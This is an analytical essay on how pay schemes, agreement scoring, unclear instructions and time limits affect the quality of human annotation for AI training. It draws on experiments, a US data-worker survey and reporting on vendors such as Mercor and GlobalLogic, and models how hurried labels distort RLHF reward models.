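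Annotators can also make the same errors for reasons other than shortcuts. Beck also found that people became slightly less likely to label statements as hateful or offensive as they worked through a task, and that splitting the questions across two screens changed their answers. People who see the same screens would tend to err in the same direction, regardless of how they are paid.

### Paying annotators to agree

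A client can also make pay depend on other annotators' answers. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 social, financial and mixed incentive schemes for workers doing content analysis on Mechanical Turk. The workers were most accurate when their pay depended on anticipating their fellow workers' answers to the same questions. Asking people to think about their peers helped when the researchers combined it with money.

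The result makes sense for questions that most people can answer if they try. A worker who expects the others to find the right answer can best predict their answers by finding it too. The scheme also needs no gold items, so workers have none to recognise.

Paying annotators for agreement could go badly wrong on a question that most of them rush, because it gives the others a financial reason to do the same. In the question about the two medicines, for example, the fluent answer is wrong. Suppose a client pays 10 cents for matching another annotator, and seven in ten annotators pick the fluent answer on sight. Picking it earns 7 cents on average, while spending ten minutes looking up the medicines and picking the right answer earns 3 cents. An annotator with a time limit may not be able to look them up at all.

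Munir and colleagues think it is common for data workers in insecure jobs to give the answer they believe the client wants, instead of their honest judgement, to avoid losing money. This is their interpretation of a large and varied literature, and it does not show how often workers do this or how many labels they change. It fits the fear of rejection that Mechanical Turk workers report.

Whether such conformity does harm depends on what the client wants the annotators for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's ratings. Annotators may apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about facts or public opinion. Or, as representatives of the public, they may have some authority of their own to decide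 how the chatbot should behave.

When annotators are meant to apply the designers' judgement, gold items and agreement scores both make sense, because an annotator who departs from that judgement has by definition made a mistake. Agreement scores also make sense when the labels are meant as evidence about facts. But Coyne argues that if the annotators represent a divided public, there is no reason to expect them to agree, and scoring them on agreement defeats the purpose.

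Developers have differed on whether to select annotators by agreement. OpenAI's researchers, who said in 2022 that they were training a model on their own preferences, generally avoided hiring annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That same year, Anthropic's researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, though they banned a few whose work was very poor.

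### Disagreement about chatbot answers

Recent studies suggest that when one answer wins, the others often have considerable support too. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot answers to 107 questions on which local opinion might differ. Three people judged each question, and each could accept as many of the three answers as they liked. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers each won approval from two or more judges, so keeping only the favourite would have discarded another answer that most of the judges also accepted.

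For example, some people date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. An annotator paid to match the majority would have to guess which date the others had in mind.

The 79% is, however, about what random acceptance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each of them had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The figure shows that people found many answers acceptable, which choosing one winner conceals, but it doesn't show that the losing answers reflected distinct cultural points of view. For evidence of that, Chua and colleagues rely on the reasons participants wrote down.

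Some disagreement may not reflect real opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people answering surveys often make up a view on the spot and may give a different one a few months later. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from data on chatbot ratings, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency may not account for the whole figure, since removing people at random would also have changed some close votes, but a client who keeps every dissenting label will still keep some noise.

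Ghafouri and colleagues describe another kind of disagreement that consistency checks miss. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each may answer carefully and consistently, but they will still disagree because they are judging different things. Developers often filter out items with high disagreement or give them less weight in training, whether the disagreement comes from carelessness or from different interpretations.

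None of these studies paid some raters for agreement and others for honest answers, so they don't show that agreement scores cause annotators to hide their views. Chua and colleagues paid their participants in line with the Malaysian minimum wage and did not ask them to match anyone. Repeating their study with a bonus for matching the majority would show how much the bonus reduces the variety of answers.

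### Poor labels from poor instructions

If annotators disagree because nobody has told them what "helpful" means, changing their pay will not help much. Coyne suspects that vague instructions partly explain why agreement in chatbot rating is often low. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) tested clearer instructions and extra pay in the same experiment. They hired 307 people on Prolific to judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for a wheelchair user.

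The instructions came in three versions, modelled on the legal distinction between a rule (do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour) and a standard (do not drive too fast). The standard required only that wheelchair users be able to get in without another person's help. The full rules prohibited steps at the entrance, allowed a doorstep of up to 2 centimetres, and required ramps to have a handrail. The incomplete rules left out the 2-centimetre allowance and the handrail.

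| Instructions | Accuracy | Seconds per photograph | Said the instructions "helped a lot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rules | 85.6% | 2.95 | 56% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | not significantly different from full rules | 40% |
| Standard | 74.9% | 2.56 | 43% |

Annotators given the full rules were 14% more accurate than those given the standard, a difference of about 11 percentage points. Half the annotators could also earn £3 on top of their basic £4.50 if at least eight out of ten randomly chosen answers were right. Any photograph could be one of the ten, so they had no separate test items to look out for. The bonus raised accuracy by only about two points, from 78.2% to 80.1%, though annotators who could earn it spent 27% longer on each photograph. Its effect was statistically significant only among those with the full rules, perhaps because extra effort helps little when annotators don't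 know what to look for. Annotators with both the full rules and the chance of a bonus were the most accurate, at 87.5% in the paper's abstract and 86.7% in its results section.

The experiment supports the view that poor labels often come from poor instructions, but it probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers graded answers against the full rules, so an annotator given only the standard might reasonably accept a gentle ramp without a handrail and be marked wrong. Most of the gain came from the details missing from the incomplete rules, which suggests that many of the "errors" were of this kind. Laux and colleagues reply that the rules came from German building codes, that clients should not want a variety of opinions on accessibility, and that annotators with the full rules still made mistakes. These points are true, but annotators with the full rules still had an advantage because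 they had seen the criteria used to grade their answers.

Majority voting would not have solved the problem either. Annotators who had the standard were right only 60% of the time on entrances that were not barrier-free. If most of them accepted the same ramps without handrails, taking the majority of five votes would have produced the same wrong labels.

In a later commentary, *Better pay, clearer guidance*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2025) argue that AI developers have an economic reason to invest in both instructions and pay, because better labels can make better systems. The 2024 experiment can't show how much clear rules would protect quality from piece rates, since everyone in it earned a fixed sum for the whole batch and so had a similar reason to hurry. Rules also take time to apply, and Laux and colleagues note that a client who pays by the image doesn't pay for that extra time.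 At the speeds in the table, an annotator paid by the image would earn about 13% less an hour under the full rules than under the vague standard.

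## Speed targets in commercial AI training work

Many companies that train and test AI models now advertise hourly pay, under which an annotator loses no pay by working carefully through a long set of rules. But they often set an expected time for each task, track the work with software and drop people who are slow, so an annotator who takes an extra five minutes to look something up may lose the job.

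### Hourly wages and expected times

On 4 December 2026, the platforms recruiting for this work listed 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the median advertised rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes even higher offers to attorneys.

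A more ordinary advert, Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, offers $50 to $60 an hour to write research questions, answers and evaluation materials for 10 to 20 hours a week. Mercor supplies AI developers with professionals who produce training data. It hires them as independent contractors and can end a project early "depending on needs and performance".

Adverts don't show how many hours workers get, and a count of roles with hourly rates doesn't show how much work is still paid by the piece. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes a Venezuelan labeller in Colombia who earned 5 to 25 US cents a task on five platforms. It also reports that Remotasks, a Scale AI subsidiary, paid around one cent for tasks that could take hours, while its sister company Outlier offered specialists $30 to $50 an hour. Scale AI replied that it makes its pay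 bands clear and that its hourly rates at least match the local minimum wage.

Many managers judge whether an hourly worker is fast enough by using an average estimated time, or AET, for each kind of task. This is measured day work, except that the workers are at home. If the AET is five minutes, a rater should finish 12 tasks an hour.

Factories used a related method a century ago. Charles Bedaux, a French-born consultant who founded his firm in Cleveland in 1916, measured all kinds of work in a single unit, the B. One B was the amount of work an ordinary person should do in a minute, including an allowance for rest that grew with the strain of the job, so a worker at the normal pace scored 60 Bs an hour. Anyone who scored more got a bonus on top of the hourly wage, commonly three-quarters of the value of the extra Bs, and the remainder went to supervisors and other staff. With that bonus,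 a worker paid 60 cents an hour who scored 80 Bs in an hour earned 75 cents.

AETs, like Bs, let a manager compare a person who rates search results with one who checks facts. Measured day work keeps the standard but drops the bonus, so it more closely resembles AI training work, where finishing early often earns nothing extra. But factory workers on measured day work usually had a steady job and a full week's wages, while many data workers earn nothing when the tasks run out.

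### What US data workers report

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The researchers tested the survey on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages describe the respondents rather than the whole workforce.

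The respondents worked for 28 vendors, the companies that supply data work to AI developers. They earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they got paid when no tasks were available.

About 69% of those surveyed, or roughly 110 people, had AETs. More than half of them, or at least a third of everyone surveyed, thought the AETs were often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because of the time allowed, and 33% did so frequently every week.

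Only 14% of respondents thought their employers' metrics for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. The headline figure of 87% who were "regularly" assigned tasks without adequate training includes people who said it happened about once a month, but only 46% said it happened at least several times a week.

Some of the interviews describe rules much harsher than an ordinary time standard. A rater at Telus, one of the vendors, said that a task might allow five minutes to check a three-hour YouTube video, and that anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. The table applies such a limit to a rater on $15 an hour.

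| Minutes spent on the task | Pay without a limit | Pay with a five-minute limit | Hourly earnings with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $15.00 |
| 5 | $1.25 | $1.25 | $15.00 |
| 10 | $2.50 | $1.25 | $7.50 |

The five-minute limit turns the wage into a piece rate of $1.25 for anyone who needs longer. The guaranteed wage in Roy's machine shop did the opposite by putting slow pieceworkers on a time rate.

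A former Outlier worker described tasks that expired after an hour and paid nothing if unfinished. Other tasks allowed two hours to make a chatbot misbehave, and paid nothing if it didn't. A worker close to the one-hour deadline has a strong reason to submit poor work, because a careful answer submitted five minutes late earns nothing.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that this lack of control over the work leads to riskier AI systems, but they didn't check any labels. Their respondents can reliably say whether they had time to watch a video or read an essay, but are less able to say how many of their answers were wrong as a result, particularly as some never learned why a task had been rejected. Haste may not be the main cause of errors. A fact-checker in Florida guessed that 75% of poor or unusable work came from bad instructions, which were often revised three or four times in quick succession.

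### The raters of Google's AI

Complaints about speed go back to the early days of Google's chatbot, then called Bard. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarizes a Bloomberg investigation of contractors at Appen and Accenture, some of whom reviewed Bard's answers at "breakneck speeds" for as little as $14 an hour.

Fraizer (2025) reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese firm Hitachi, employed about 1,400 raters on Google's products. Generalists started at $16 an hour, and "super raters", who usually had higher degrees, earned $20 or more.

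A worker at Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's subcontractors, told the union's researchers that she checked facts all day with five minutes per task. Another recalled the head of the Google rating projects telling staff, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". At five minutes a task, a rater does 96 tasks in eight hours, and the 97% accuracy target that GlobalLogic workers described would allow about three mistakes in that time.

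The target would be a safeguard against haste if the firm could tell which answers were right. A worker in Texas said the written guidance did not cover the range of chatbot answers that raters saw. Fraizer adds that GlobalLogic stopped content moderators from asking each other too many questions. A rater who is unsure and can't ask may guess, and a reviewer who would have made the same guess may not notice if it is wrong.

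Google also made it harder to decline a task. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the company used to encourage raters to pass specialized content to someone with more knowledge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. This avoids delays, but a rater who doesn't know chemistry may then rate a chemistry answer on its grammar.

GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google said Hitachi employed the raters and was responsible for their working conditions. Neither company addressed whether five minutes is enough to check a fact.

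### Shrinking time limits at Mercor

The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a feature that 科技迷M (2026) published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). Much of the feature is about Mercor, which says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Many of them write rubrics, detailed lists of what a good chatbot answer must contain.

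Almost all the workers said that as projects went on, the demands grew, the time limits shrank and the pay fell. Katya, a former journalist, moved from one project to a nearly identical one that paid $8 an hour less. In the same time, she now had to find questions the chatbot couldn't answer correctly as well as write the rubrics. Mercor removed people who could not keep up and replaced them with new recruits. Roy's workmates feared such tightening and limited their output to prevent it, but Mercor's contractors could hardly do the same when the firm could replace them easily.

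Some workers made themselves look faster than they were. Mercor tracked a screenwriter called Chris with Insightful, a program that timed his work to the second and prompted him to confirm he was still working if he typed nothing for a few minutes. He could lose pay for time the software classed as unproductive. Chris turned the program off while he read the instructions, and if he ran over the time limit, he turned it off again and finished the task unpaid.

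Suppose a task takes six hours and the worker records four and a half. At $50 an hour, the worker earns $225, or $37.50 for each hour worked. The manager sees a good answer completed in four and a half hours and may conclude that the limit was generous. Recording too few hours made Chris's tasks look easier, whereas Roy's workmates slowed down on new jobs to make them look harder. Chris's work may still have been careful, so the recorded time is a poor guide to its quality.

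The software may also discourage care more directly. A lawyer reading a long judgment before writing a rubric may type nothing for 20 minutes, and a program that tracks keyboard activity could record that time as idle.

The companies told Dzieza that they need such software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from cheating, by which they mean using AI. They have a fair point, since a client who pays by the hour can't trust every timesheet. In Longreads, a screenwriter named Fowler describes abruptly losing work on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

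Both accounts depend on people who were willing to talk to journalists or write about their own experience. Thirty interviews can show that Mercor's time limits shrank on some projects, but not how often that happens across a workforce of 30,000 people a week.

### Why a vendor may want speed

Mercor and its competitor micro1 have each published a guide that advises AI developers to pay annotators by the hour. Both firms sell hourly work, so they stand to gain if developers follow the advice. Neither guide includes data on label errors. Their reasoning about piece rates is close to Hart's. Mercor warns that annotators paid per task will take shortcuts, rush through the instructions and choose the easier items. micro1 adds that these annotators have less reason to ask questions when something is unclear.

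The guides also explain how a piece rate can put pressure on annotators who are paid by the hour. If an AI developer pays the vendor a fixed price per task and the vendor pays its annotators by the hour, micro1 says the vendor has a strong incentive to hurry them and deliver the lowest quality the contract allows. Both firms prefer to charge a percentage on top of the annotators' pay. In the table, an annotator earns $30 an hour, and the developer pays the vendor either $20 a task or the annotator's wage plus 30%.

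| Time per task | Annotator's pay | Vendor keeps, at $20 a task | Vendor keeps, at a 30% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | $10.00 | $10.00 | $3.00 |
| 30 minutes | $15.00 | $5.00 | $4.50 |
| 45 minutes | $22.50 | loses $2.50 | $6.75 |

Cutting the time from 30 minutes to 20 doubles what the vendor keeps under the fixed price. A manager at that vendor has much the same incentive as a pieceworker, and can act on it by shortening the time limits.

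micro1 suggests that a percentage fee can align everyone's incentives, but the last column shows that it rewards the vendor for slow work. Mercor's guide mentions that hourly annotators may waste time and that vendors may recommend overqualified people, but not that the vendor's own fee grows with the hours. A developer can limit the problem by auditing the hours, as micro1 advises, or by giving the next project to a faster vendor. Either response can bring the time pressure back.

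That may be what happened at Mercor. Mercor says it charges a fixed percentage, so it should have had little to gain from hurrying people. Yet its workers described shrinking time limits. Perhaps clients set budgets and deadlines, or some of Mercor's contracts differ from the guide. Outsiders can't tell because the contracts are private.

Mercor's guide says that hourly workers may still feel "slight pressure" to choose fast tasks, depending on how managers measure their performance. It also suggests capping the paid time per task, but warns that a cap discourages people from taking on complex work. The Telus rater with the three-hour video had such a cap.

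### Shortcuts that checks may miss

Skipping hard items can make a project's accuracy look better. Suppose 20 of every 100 items are hard, and annotators get 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. Overall accuracy is 88%. If they skip half of the hard items, accuracy on the remaining 90 rises to 91%, even though the annotators are no more careful than before. The developer also gets fewer examples of the hard cases, which are often the most useful for its model. A skipped item does no harm if it reaches someone with the time or knowledge to handle it, but the survey doesn't show how often that happened.

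A reviewer may also fail to notice that a rater skipped the research, because the rater's click looks the same either way. More reviews may help. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026) describes a project in which each submission gets two reviews at the data company Handshake AI and a third at OpenAI. If each reviewer independently catches 80% of errors, only 0.8% get past all three. But if none of them has time to look up a claim, an error that only a lookup would reveal gets past all three.

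Some workers have a chatbot do the job. One retail specialist Dzieza interviewed had to write requests that a chatbot would fail to carry out. As her time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written and, if so, had it rewrite the text.

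*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that multiple OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI, out of a workforce of "thousands and thousands". The firings don't show how common AI use was, because they leave out contractors who weren't caught. There seems to be no public estimate of how many contractors at commercial vendors use AI this way, or of whether tighter time limits make it more common. The retail specialist's account suggests that tighter limits do, but contractors with plenty of time may also use AI to save effort.

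The developer has paid for a human judgement that is independent of the machine, and a contractor who relies on a chatbot doesn't provide one, even though the chatbot's answer may well be better than a tired person's. If a contractor asks one chatbot whether another's medical answer is correct, and both make the same mistake, the developer records the mistake as confirmed by a person.

### From hurried labels to trained models

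Mercor tells clients that models trained on human feedback are particularly sensitive to bad data, and that saving 10% on labels isn't worth the cost of retraining a model. It gives no figures for either claim. As with majority voting, the harm from bad data depends heavily on whether annotators make different mistakes or the same one.

Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, but haste reverses a fifth of their choices at random. The share who choose A falls to

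0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

A reward model trained on these choices still learns that A is better. A common method sets the difference between the two answers' scores at ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share who prefer A. The difference falls from 2.2 to 1.0, so the model learns a preference about half as strong. The developer can offset some of the noise by buying more labels. On close comparisons, it would need about 2.8 times as many to be equally sure which answer people prefer.

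More labels don't help if hurried raters all use the same shortcut. Suppose 60% of careful raters prefer a short, correct answer to a long, padded one, but 30% of the ratings come from people who pick the longer answer without reading either. The short answer then gets 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, of the choices. A reward model trained on these ratings learns to score the padded answer higher, and more ratings of the same kind only make the wrong result more certain.

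A mistake in a rubric can affect more of the training than a mistake in a single rating. If a hurried lawyer leaves out the requirement to check whether a law is still in force, and the developer uses the rubric to grade 1,000 answers during training, the omission affects every grade.

Developers also worry about "model collapse", the decline in quality when models train on text that other models wrote. The best-known demonstrations trained each model on the output of the one before it, over several generations. They don't show how much damage a small share of chatbot-written answers would do in a large collection of human-written ones.

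These calculations show how hurried labels could affect a model, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of label errors under different time limits on a commercial project, or traced such errors to the behaviour of a released model. The workers paid by time in the planet-hunting experiment had no quota, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate hourly workers with a quota would be.

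A vendor and a developer could run the missing experiment together. The vendor would randomly assign some workers a limit of eight hours per task and others three and a half. Experts who didn't know which limit applied would then recheck the results without a deadline. The developer would train one model on each set and compare the models. The vendor would also have to find out how long people worked with the timer off, since unpaid hours like Chris's could make the short limit look harmless.
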